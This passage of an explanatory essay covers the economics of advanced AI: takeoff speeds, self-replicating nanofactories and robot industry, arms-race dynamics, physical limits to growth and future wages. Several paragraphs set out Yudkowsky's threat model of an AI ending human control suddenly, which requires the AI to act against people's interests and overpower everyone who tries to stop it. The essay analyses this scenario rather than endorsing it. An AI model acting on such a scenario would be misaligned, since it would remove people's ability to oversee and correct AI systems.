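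AI also helps more with some parts of its own development than with others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Overall efficiency only roughly doubles, because the other process still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI exhausts the easy gains in one area and progress slows until AI can improve the next.

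Deliberate restrictions can also slow research, though the computing they free up tends to go to other work. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the computing they lost went to other models.

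None of these limits is permanent. A shortage of computing ties the speed of AI research to how fast people build and power chips, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That is extremely fast by economic standards, but investment, prices and construction times still help determine it. An explosion would fall outside every economic model only if software kept improving rapidly on existing chips. The evidence so far neither establishes this nor rules it out.

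### A sudden end with no boom before it

AI could also become very good at research without raising output much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as coding and optimising algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. If only the narrow abilities improved, AI research could still accelerate, but output might barely change during the acceleration.

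Yudkowsky went further in written discussions with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2021, arguing that the world economy might grow at its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to end human control. Regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep even capable earlier systems from building houses or treating patients on a large scale, but they would not stop a system that didn't need permission. In that case, nobody could predict the change from growth figures.

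Christiano had proposed a test for such views in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

The test depends mainly on how quickly the growth rate rises. Suppose world growth starts at 3% and the rate doubles every two years. The first four-year doubling then ends after 6.8 years, and the first one-year doubling begins 1.7 years later, so Christiano's condition holds. If the rate instead doubles every six months, the first one-year doubling begins after 1.7 years, before any four-year doubling has finished. From the same starting point, the condition fails if the growth rate doubles faster than about once a year.

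Christiano's main argument is that investment leaves little room for a sudden jump in AI capability. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, and companies will pay for it and compete to improve it. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution did produce a jump, since chimpanzee brains differ from ours mainly in size, yet chimpanzees have nothing close to human technology. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies deliberately try to make useful systems, so they should find the intermediate steps.

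His argument is convincing for abilities that companies can sell, but weaker for research that a laboratory keeps to itself and for a final phase too short to affect sales. In the earlier example with returns of 2, all the doublings after the eighth happen in the last two and a half months. Statistical offices usually publish output figures once a quarter, so even accurate figures would arrive too late.

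Ordinary growth figures are therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since he and the defenders of gradual models both expect them. If very capable AI exists for years while output grows normally, that would count against Christiano's forecast, but it would not favor a sudden end over an economy full of weak links. Other evidence can distinguish these views, such as the speed of research inside laboratories, revenue from AI, and the gap between the top two laboratories.

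If Yudkowsky is right, a gradual model could be accurate about output, wages and prices for decades and then fail within weeks, because people would no longer own or trade anything. Better estimates or an added equation for research feedback would not fix this. Rapid improvement alone would not cause this failure. The AI would also have to act against people's interests and be able to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, including people with other AI systems.

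Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast to disagree about, which was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, but only modestly, since he had thought the result about twice as likely as Christiano did. It is also evidence about how fast AI learns mathematics, which Yudkowsky had never expected to show up in world output.

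## Would self-reproducing factories take production out of the market?

An AI needs chips, robots and power plants no matter how good it becomes at research. As long as other people own the mines and factories, the AI has to buy from them, and a model with prices still describes part of what happens. Yudkowsky expected AI to escape this dependence by inventing nanotechnology. He was drawing on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992) that programmable machines could build products by placing atoms or molecules where the design requires them. The economic dispute over this process, called molecular manufacturing, is mostly about the possibility that such machines might make copies of themselves.

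### A machine that copies itself

Drexler first imagined tiny self-reproducing factories that would wander the landscape like bacteria, but later preferred factories the size of a refrigerator, fed with a few standard chemicals. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, works out the household economics of a smaller, 10 kg factory that turns piped gas, such as propane, into 1 kg of goods an hour. If it runs half the time, it would make 4,400 kg a year. A family of four uses up about 1,600 kg of food and other everyday goods a year. The remaining 2,800 kg would be enough for 14 cars, if a car of diamond-like material weighs 200 kg.

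At that rate the machine could make its own weight in ten hours. If it and its copies could all copy themselves, there would be 1,024 machines after 100 hours. Freitas supposes that a machine might cost $10 to make and sell for $4,400. At that margin, any buyer could make copies and undercut the manufacturer, until the price fell close to the cost of materials and energy. Ordinary machines stay expensive because people and other machines have to spend time making them, but a machine that copies itself in ten hours cannot stay scarce for long unless someone prevents the copying.

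Freitas assumes that manufacturers will sell only machines that cannot build more machines, because no company would pay to develop a product that its customers could reproduce, and governments would worry about home-made weapons.

His figures also suggest that copying would matter less to consumers than one might think. Spread over ten years of output, the machine's price of 4,400 dollars adds 10 cents to each kilogram of goods, while licences, taxes, insurance and regulation add at least 20 cents. If the machine cost only 10 dollars, the minimum would fall from 30 cents a kilogram to about 20, excluding the cost of the gas. Goods would still have prices, though most of that 20 cents would go to governments and the owners of designs.

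### Gubrud's forecast

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, expected a much worse outcome. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that local production from local materials would gradually replace international trade in both goods and raw materials, and that employers would stop needing workers. Wage labour and global markets would "evaporate" as the basis of the world system, and he admitted he did not know what would replace them. City dwellers would have no work and no growing economy to provide it, while people who already owned land and industry would keep their property. Countries that live by selling labour or minerals would become dependent on the powers that had the technology.

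The end of trade would also remove a reason for peace, and the new machines would make it worthwhile to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership is disputed. The factories would also make an arms race very hard to stop. Gubrud supposed that a basic machine might copy itself in about 15 minutes. A country that started 15 minutes after its rival would then have half as many machines, and a country that started an hour late would have a sixteenth as many, so neither side could safely wait to see whether the other had begun. The side that struck first would have the advantage at sea and in orbit, where the two sides' weapons would mix at close range.

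Gubrud expected these changes to take time. He thought the first systems would be slower and need special facilities and feedstocks, that several countries would probably get them at about the same time, and that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the technology was very refined. He also thought that AI able to run a whole arms industry would create the same instability without nanotechnology.

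### Does a forecast of war refute a forecast of wages?

Yudkowsky sent Hanson this paper in 1998 as an objection to Hanson's growth model, and wrote that Gubrud used essentially the same assumptions as Hanson. But output in Hanson's model doubles every 18 months, about 50,000 times as long as Gubrud's doubling time of 15 minutes. At Hanson's pace, a country that starts a month late is only 4% behind. Yudkowsky also had a worry that did not depend on doubling times. He wrote that, judging by the Middle Ages, people who do not work for a living tend to take up wars of conquest.

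Hanson had already read Gubrud and corresponded with him at length. He took Gubrud to be arguing that new technology in general makes war more likely. He was not persuaded, because technology now changes much faster than it did a thousand years ago and wars are not clearly worse. This reply misses the specific danger in Gubrud's case, that a country could double its arsenal before its rivals noticed. No country has been able to do that in the last thousand years. Hanson's remaining point is that predicting a war does not contradict his own forecasts.

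He was right about that, and his model can accommodate a surprising amount of destruction. Suppose a war destroys half of all capital, including half of the machine workers, while computer prices keep falling. Capital and computers together have a share of .77 after substitution, so output falls by about 41%. An economy that doubles every 18 months makes up that loss in about 14 months. The war could kill a large part of humanity and barely change the output forecast, because by then people would be doing almost none of the work. This is a grim answer to Yudkowsky's fear, but it means his message had not shown the equations to be wrong.

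But the calculation, like Hanson's wage rule, assumes that investors expect to keep what their machines earn. Gubrud's claim about trade and wage labour directly challenges that assumption, even if no war breaks out. If the claim is true, Hanson's forecasts could still come true, but his derivation would no longer support them. In his reply that day, Hanson addressed a prediction about war but did not defend the assumption that markets would still exist. He took up that question only in the following year.

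### Swallowing the supply chain

Yudkowsky gave a more careful version of the argument in an essay for the 2008 debate with Hanson. He noted that people had used computers to design better computers for decades, but no company or country had used this to get far ahead of the others. He thought one reason was that a firm writing better software still has to buy its chips and electricity. It cannot improve what it buys, so its progress compounds only through the work it does itself.

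A molecular factory would do nearly all of the work itself. Atoms of the same element are identical, so its surroundings would supply all the precise parts it needs, and a factory that can build solar cells can also collect its own energy. Its owner could expand production as fast as the factory can copy itself, without waiting for suppliers whose output grows at 3% a year.

Yudkowsky then conceded that he was willing to believe in a gradual transition in which nobody ever got a sudden lead. In his view, self-reproduction comes in degrees. A factory might make 25% of itself, or 90%, or 99% and still need one expensive chip from outside. By the time one country had machines that could use raw soil, others would have machines that could use prepared chemicals, and all of them would still have nuclear missiles.

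If a factory makes 90% of itself by value, the outside parts that once went into one factory are enough for ten. At 99%, they are enough for 100. That allows between six and seven doublings, after which growth depends on how fast the outside supplier can expand. The supplier of the last 1% also becomes a weak link and can charge more for its parts. A nearly self-sufficient producer can therefore grow very fast for a while, but it depends on the market most once it is large.

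He also thought design would remain hard after manufacturing became easy. He found Drexler suitably cautious in *Nanosystems* except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails immediately, visibly and without side effects. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do useful things. Similarly, a country with the first self-copying machines would not have a new weapon until someone had designed one, so a one-week lead might be worth very little.

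This concession holds only while people do the designing. Yudkowsky went on to imagine human minds running as software on molecular computers at 10,000 times normal speed, so that an hour's lead was worth more than a year of engineering. He did not believe this would happen, but used it to argue that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain, and then their research, in-house. Today a laboratory battery that stores 50% more energy is merely news, because a company would have to build a new factory to sell it. The same battery might start a military crisis if every rival could rebuild its weapons around it within minutes.

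His argument about factories therefore depends on self-improving AI, because without it the factory's owner could manufacture without limit but would run short of things worth making.

### What would become cheap?

Economists usually ask which costs a new technology removes. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, does this for nanotechnology by adding one assumption at a time:

| Scenario | New assumption | Effect on costs |
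|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can place some atoms where they want them | New products; no general fall in costs |
| General plants | One kind of plant makes many kinds of goods | Design and retooling become cheaper |
| Local production | Small, almost fully automatic plants stand in or near homes | Production labour and delivery of goods mostly disappear |
| Over-capacity | Plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle | The cost of using a plant is close to zero as well |
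| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | Over-capacity can arrive suddenly |

Capital is already almost free in the fourth scenario, so self-reproduction mainly changes the speed. People would still pay for energy, materials, waste disposal, marketing, regulation and, above all, design. Hanson compares this to software and music, which support large industries despite costing almost nothing to copy. He imagines companies selling "lifestyle packages", subscriptions to thousands of designs for clothes, furniture and food. Whoever owned the technical standard for home factories could be as powerful as Microsoft was in personal computers. Production in the narrow sense would leave the market, much as printing a letter has, but people would still buy what they need to produce things.

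Hanson partly conceded Gubrud's point, writing that self-reproduction could give the first power to achieve it a large, sudden and therefore destabilising advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how expensive production was just before self-reproduction was achieved, and its suddenness depends on the copying time, the length of the lead, and whether designs that exploit the new machines already exist.

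Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* estimates that around 2000, manufacturing took about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in manufacturing took about 5%. Nanotechnology directly promises to make only that capital cheap. If the 5% vanished and people used the freed resources to produce more of everything in the same proportions, output would rise by 1 / 0.95, or 5.3%. If all the costs of manufacturing vanished, it would rise by 1 / 0.85, or 18%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between manufacturing and everything else, the gains are 8% and 26%. Even the largest gain equals only five or six years of growth at the 4.3% rate in his model.

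These are one-time gains, but self-copying machines could keep getting cheaper, and Hanson's growth formula can cover that case too. If the cost of manufacturing capital halves every two years, as computer prices do in his model, moving .05 from the share of ordinary capital to the share of computers raises growth from 4.3% to 7.9%. If the cost of all manufacturing falls that fast, which also moves .10 from labour's share, growth reaches about 19%. That would be extraordinary, but well below the 45% that follows from replacing human labour throughout the economy.

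Making all manufacturing cheap also requires much more than control over atoms. Hanson points out that a factory able to make anything from a design file would have to plan production, check quality, handle waste and recover from errors without help. That requires AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. If such AI exists, it can also do most other jobs, and those jobs account for the larger gain.

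His remaining argument is that producers who trade do better than self-sufficient ones. Cells and tribes are nearly self-sufficient, and he suspects this makes self-sufficiency look more natural than it is. (Yudkowsky agreed about biology, where evolution builds reproduction into everything, including single cells.) The modern world is rich because specialists supply one another. Small isolated producers keep getting more capable, but small producers that trade also improve and stay ahead.

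Growth rates make this argument stronger. If a factory that makes everything itself doubles every 15 months, and one that buys some parts from specialists doubles every 12, the trading factory will have grown four times as much after ten years. But it keeps this advantage only if the specialists can keep up, and a supplier that relies on human workers, in an economy that doubles every 16 years, would soon fall behind. The fast factories would then trade with each other and buy less and less from everyone else. Hanson has a good case that no single factory would be better off self-sufficient, but the automated part of the economy might still stop needing the human part.

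### Eighteen carbon atoms

Molecular manufacturing now has some experimental results, from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. They scattered upright molecules over one piece of silicon, each carrying a carbon pair at its tip. They then lowered a second, flat piece of silicon onto one of these molecules, with no voltage applied, until the pair bonded to it. When they pulled the two pieces apart, the pair stayed attached to the second piece. The experiment took place at four degrees above absolute zero, and every pair required a fresh molecule.

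Their largest pattern is an X made of 18 carbon atoms. They also attached a second pair on top of the first to make four-atom chains, a small advance from patterning a surface towards building upwards. The success rate per step ranged from 84% to 97%. At 93%, the rate for a single isolated pair, nine steps in a row would all succeed about half the time, but 100 in a row would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

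*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports companion experiments on bare silicon, where the same carbon-carrying molecule gave the intended result only 40–60% of the time. After the team replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a warmer 77 degrees above absolute zero. They used the new molecule to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and in some cases to pick up a stray atom left by an earlier step. So a better tool can improve reliability quickly, and a crude form of error correction already exists.

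None of this work is close to producing a factory. Freitas, a co-author of both papers, assumed a machine of 10 kg. That much carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms, and reaching that number from 18 takes about 84 doublings. This count overstates the remaining work in one way, because the first microscopic machine able to copy itself would supply most of the doublings. But nobody has built any part of such a machine by this method. Chemists make the molecular tools by ordinary chemistry, and a large microscope moves them. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed the field, was highly uncertain whether anyone could make tiny self-replicating machines at all.

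### Robots that build robots

A self-reproducing factory could be as large as the world's entire industry. Industry already makes all the machines it uses, but it needs people to do the work that the machines don't. If robots did that work, industry as a whole could copy itself without any new physics or chemistry.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work, and argues that the same AI could control robots. A 30,000-dollar robot that works day and night, replacing labor paid 30 dollars an hour, pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more cautious example, in which a return of 200% a year pays back the investment in under six months.

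Payback times are a poor guide to growth, though, because competition between robots drives down the price of their work. At 3 dollars an hour, the same robot takes nearly 14 months to pay for itself. Somebody also has to produce the steel, electricity and buildings that robots need.

Binder therefore uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. The principle is clearest with a single industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and needs k dollars of equipment, a fraction d of which wears out every year. If the owners reinvest everything that is left,

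growth = (1 − a) / k − d

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, and everything left after materials reinvested, growth is 61% a year and output doubles in under 14 months. If people instead consume four fifths of what is left, roughly as they do now, growth is 4.3% and doubling takes 16 years, even though the machines are the same. Reinvesting everything would be pointless today because there would be no workers for the extra factories, but robots could do that work.

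With many industries, the numbers a, k and d become tables, and a computer uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) gives Binder's full calculation, which includes worse ores, construction delays and the cost of robots and computing. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026) he lets producers drop offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and go back to older methods that used more labour and less machinery.

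| What the estimate assumes | Output doubles every |
|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, everything reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| The same, but people consume part of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Methods chosen for cheap robot labour, everything reinvested | 4 to 8 months |
| A miniature machine shop (a reader's estimate) | about 5 weeks |

The last row comes from an engineer who commented on Binder's work and argued that many industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is five times smaller. Molecular machines would take this much further. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells at up to 200 steps a second. Living things are the fastest self-replicators. Duckweed can double in less than two days, and one bacterium in under ten minutes. Fast reproduction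 is therefore physically possible, although these organisms do not make machine tools.

Binder's basic calculation assumes fixed proportions, which works against his conclusion. No industry can make up for a shortage of steel with more plastic, so the elasticity of substitution is zero, the value at which weak links do the most damage. The economy in his calculation still doubles every year because robots can make more of each weak link. A weak link stops growth only if nobody can reproduce it. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown 20-fold.

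He measures physical output, not GDP, so his forecast does not strictly contradict the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's historical run. Output of steel and robots could double every year while falling prices kept their share of GDP small.

Readers have questioned other parts of the series. One asked who would buy a car every other day. If people own the factories, growth at full speed makes sense only if they are willing to postpone most of their consumption. Binder answers that firms and states will reinvest to avoid falling behind each other. That is plausible, but it means rivalry rather than consumer demand drives his fastest cases. Others expect advanced chips to slow growth, because the machines that make them are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder thinks chips are too small a part of total capital to matter that much, but says he has not examined the question in detail.

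The biggest assumption, made before any of the arithmetic, is that full automation will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, rightly noted that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder says that a forecast of slow growth is in effect a forecast that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

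### How the robots would get started

A robot economy would have to buy its first machines from the existing one. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026) represents this as a stock of automated capital that grows at its own rate g, while investors add a fraction s of GDP every year. If GDP stays roughly constant in the meantime, after t years

automated capital = (s × GDP / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

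If g is 59% a year, Binder's central figure for 2017 methods, and investment is 1% of GDP, automated capital is worth a full year's GDP after 6.9 years. Investing 5% of GDP shortens this to 4.3 years but does not change the eventual growth rate.

Binder's more detailed simulation closely resembles an ordinary investment boom. Investors bid against each other for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise at first, and factories may even hire more people. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. A gradual substitution model that includes the cost of building capital can describe all of this. Binder thinks that once the automated sector is large, it needs neither human labour nor anything from the rest of the economy. Its hundreds of industries would still buy from each other, so a market of some kind would remain,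 but people who owned no part of the sector would have little to sell in that market.

Robots and molecular machines might also arrive in sequence. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* distinguishes three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots reproduce on their own, then atomically precise manufacturing arrives. In that order, molecular factories would enter an economy where machines were already cheap. Their arrival would then be less of a shock by Hanson's test, which compares costs with those just before.

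Gubrud's arms race depends on how far ahead a short head start puts a country. Suppose two rivals start from the same size and one begins to expand a month earlier:

| Production doubles every | Leader's advantage after a one-month head start |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% |
| 4 months | 19% |
| 5 weeks | 83% |
| 1 week | 20 times |

At Binder's speeds, a rival has months to notice and respond, and nuclear deterrence probably still works. The pressure to strike first that Gubrud described would begin when doubling takes weeks, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling. Even with slower growth, a long lead matters. If the economy doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production, which it could turn into weapons without needing workers to build them or many soldiers to use them.

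The same independence would change domestic politics. Governments have needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had to offer them something in return. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. In such a state, people would keep their shares in the factories only if a government that no longer needed them was still willing to enforce their claims.

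## What happens to growth, wages and trade at physical limits?

A factory that copies itself still needs energy, land and materials, so it cannot keep doubling forever. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, calculates that even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because of such physical limits, Trammell and Korinek treat models of endless growth as paths an economy might follow for some time, until land or energy stops it.

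### How far away are the limits?

The best-known limit on computing is Landauer's bound, the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times as much.

Chips of the present type can close only part of that gap, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy, even a simple operation switches at least 30 transistors, and charging the wires between transistors takes still more energy. The paper's central estimate of maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per joule, about 200 times what chips achieved in 2023. That leaves between seven and eight doublings, which would take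 until the mid-2040s at the recent pace of one every 2.7 years.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, the one known way around Landauer's bound. A reversible computer can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it never has to erase anything. Physicists know of no minimum energy for such a computation. Ho and colleagues leave it out because it would require a very different kind of chip, so their 200-fold ceiling applies to today's technology and not to computing in general.

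Sunlight is the obvious limit for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek put human energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, which leaves room for more than 12 doublings. Erdil and Besiroglu use figures that imply a factor of about 1,100, or ten doublings. They also note that towns and other built-up land cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

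Nuclear power could supply more energy than sunlight does, but all of it would end up as heat. The heat that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming the Earth by 4°C would take added heat equal to about 6% of what the sun provides. That added heat is roughly 280 times present energy use, and climate feedbacks would lower the figure. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

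If energy and land use grow as fast as output, the economy reaches these limits after:

| Limit | Room left | Output doubles every 16 years | Every 18 months | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-up land | 67 times | 97 years | 9 years | 6 weeks |
| Waste heat (4°C of warming) | 280 times | 130 years | 12 years | 8 weeks |
| Sunlight | 5,000 times | 197 years | 18 years | 12 weeks |

The date at which growth reaches physical limits depends much more on the pace of growth than on exactly where the limits are. If the sunlight figure is wrong by a factor of four, the date shifts by the time two doublings take, which is 32 years at the old pace and two weeks at the fastest one.

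Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, applies such limits to the most extreme case, microscopic machines that turn living things into copies of themselves. He estimates that each machine would need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them down, one machine and its descendants could convert all the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. But converting each kilogram takes about 100 million joules, which end up as heat. Machines that spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months, or 7,000 times as long. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

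Other limits matter less. Wind would take more than three weeks to carry the machines round the world from a single site, but an attacker could release them at thousands of sites. A shortage of sulphur might slow replication by a factor of up to 41. Ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy to power the machines.

Freitas's calculation weakens any forecast that applies the copying time of one small machine to a whole planet or country. Growth is exponential only while the machines are few. After that, energy supply and heat removal limit how much mass they can add each day.

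### Does a high ceiling make growth slow or fast?

Sceptics cite physical limits as a reason to expect slow growth, and argue that progress in computer hardware is already slowing. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since. Progress in a technology usually slows well before it reaches a limit, so this may be an early sign of one. Some other technologies have little room left to improve. Large electric motors already turn more than 90% of their energy into motion, and signals already cross the world at close to the speed of light.

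The hardware slowdown has not yet slowed the fall in the cost of AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This means the cost halves about 3.7 times a year, while the efficiency of chips doubles only about 0.37 times a year. Most of the gain must therefore come from elsewhere, mainly better software. Software cannot improve forever either, but nobody has a physical estimate of its limit comparable to the one for chips.

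Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same limits. They argue that machines will replace people gradually for only a short time, because the ceiling is so far above human ability. They are probably right about the ceiling. Chips at the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate could perform about 2 × 10³² operations a second if they ran on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Even at the higher estimate, the chips would match 25,000 brains for every person alive.

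(Restrepo also cites a long-run figure of 10⁵⁴ operations a second for the whole economy. If each operation erased a single bit at Landauer's minimum, this would take the energy of more than seven million suns, so it says nothing about limits on Earth.)

But high physical limits don't imply that the economy would reach them quickly. An economy that doubles every 16 years would take two centuries to use up the available sunlight, and people could work in an ordinary labour market for most of that time. The critics need a separate argument that growth would be fast, such as research feedback or self-reproducing factories.

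The sceptics' case has a similar gap. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that resource limits must eventually stop growth, but ask whether this would happen before growth became explosive. Land and energy leave room for output to rise at least a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency, and a hundredfold rise would take almost 18 years at 30% a year. They also consider bottlenecks that nobody has thought of yet. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the first farmers, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, the slow growth of population. From this record alone, they estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold, but their final estimate is substantially lower.

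### A price floor in Hanson's formula

Hanson assumed that computer prices would halve every two years for ever. Physical limits make that impossible, so it is worth seeing what his growth formula gives when the fall slows or stops. Once machines do human work, his numbers make growth equal to

(growth of general technology + 0.27 × rate of decline in computer prices) / 0.23

With general technology improving at 1% a year:

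| Computer prices halve every | Growth per year | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| 10 years | 12.5% | 5.5 years |
| 50 years | 6% | 12 years |
| never | 4.3% | 16 years |
| never, and general technology stops too | 0 | never |

The 4.3% matches the growth rate before machines replaced anyone only because of the numbers Hanson happened to use. If land and other fixed resources have a share of 5%, as in Trammell and Korinek's version, rather than Hanson's 23%, technology growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 20% a year even if computer prices don't fall. Fast growth would then end only when technology in general stopped improving, or when the fixed resource became harder to replace.

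Growth would take time to fall to 4.3%, because investors would first build up more ordinary capital. With the discount rate of 2% used earlier, investors on the fast path want a return of 47% a year, so the economy has ordinary capital worth only about one year of output. At 4.3% growth they accept a little over 6%, and they keep building until that capital is worth about eight years of output. In Hanson's equations, this build-up eventually raises output to about 1,500 times what it would have been if the economy had grown at 4.3% from the day prices stopped falling. If a tenth of all capital wears out each year, the gain is still about 100-fold. An economy that had already used much of the Earth's sunlight could not complete this build-up.

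Wages would still fall after computer prices reached a floor. The wage equals what a machine worker has to earn, which on the fast path is 82% of its price each year, made up of 47% in interest and 35% to cover the fall in price. Once the price is stable, the machine has to earn only about 6% of it. Investors therefore keep adding machines until the wage has fallen to a thirteenth of its level when computer prices stopped falling. If capital wears out at 10% a year, the wage falls to a little under a fifth of that level.

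The formula therefore still gives a sensible answer when computing reaches a limit. However, Hanson's model has no equation linking the price of computers to energy, so it cannot predict when that price will stop falling. If output grew 45% a year and energy use kept pace, the economy would need all the Earth's sunlight after about 18 years. Chips would use up their 200-fold improvement in about 15 years if their efficiency doubled every two years. Hanson's 45% growth rate could therefore last one or two decades on Earth, but not permanently, unless engineers master reversible computing and the economy can produce far more with the same energy.

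### Who collects the income?

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists things that may stay scarce when AI can do most work, including energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure, trusted institutions, and goods that people want because others cannot have them. Energy is probably the most important raw material. Trammell and Korinek point out that the metals used in electronics exist at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy can extract them.

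The share formula for fast-growing inputs also gives the share of income that goes to owners of scarce resources. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a resource that earns 5% of income today earns half of all income once the other inputs are 19 times as plentiful. If those inputs doubled every 18 months, this would take a little over six years.

If everything else becomes 100 times as plentiful, total output becomes 17 times as high and the resource earns 84% of income. The owners of the resource receive about 280 times as much as before, while everyone else together receives less than three times as much. Shares in machines would be a much worse investment than the land and energy that the machines need.

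Barnett uses such scarcity to distinguish two periods. Far from the limits, more workers, human or artificial, produce more ideas, which can raise productivity fast enough to keep wages up. Close to the limits, few useful ideas are left to find, so adding workers mainly leaves each one with less land and energy. Wages then fall towards the cost of maintaining a worker, as they did for most of history before the Industrial Revolution, but the cheapest worker to maintain would now be a machine. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive, at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

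These are personal guesses, and the result depends on how closely machines replace people. In Trammell and Korinek's model with fixed land, if all technical progress makes capital more productive, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1 divided by land's share of income. With a land share of 5%, that threshold is 20, so wages fall only if people and machines are almost interchangeable. With Hanson's 23%, it is about 4. A small remaining difference between people and machines could therefore protect wages while technology improves, but it would not protect them in Barnett's second period, when technology has stopped improving.

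### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Many economists answer such forecasts with the theory of comparative advantage, which goes back to Ricardo. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than other producers would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even people who are worse than a machine at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI outperformed them in every task.

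In his example, a certain amount of computing can do a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can do an appointment worth only $200. Using the computer for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the computer does engineering and the doctor keeps her job. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same case on the grounds that people are limited by time and AI by computing, which leaves room for both.

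The example works because the amount of computing is fixed. Suppose instead that anyone can add the same amount for $100. Investors keep adding it until the last unit earns only $100 in any use, including medicine. The doctor, who provides a fifth as much value, now earns $20. If the cost of computing falls to $5, she earns $1. Her comparative advantage is still in medicine, and a patient who hires her still gets a fair deal. The theory explains who does which job, but the cost of a machine substitute caps the wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes this objection to another defender of the theory, accepting that people may keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks, but at a fraction of current wages.

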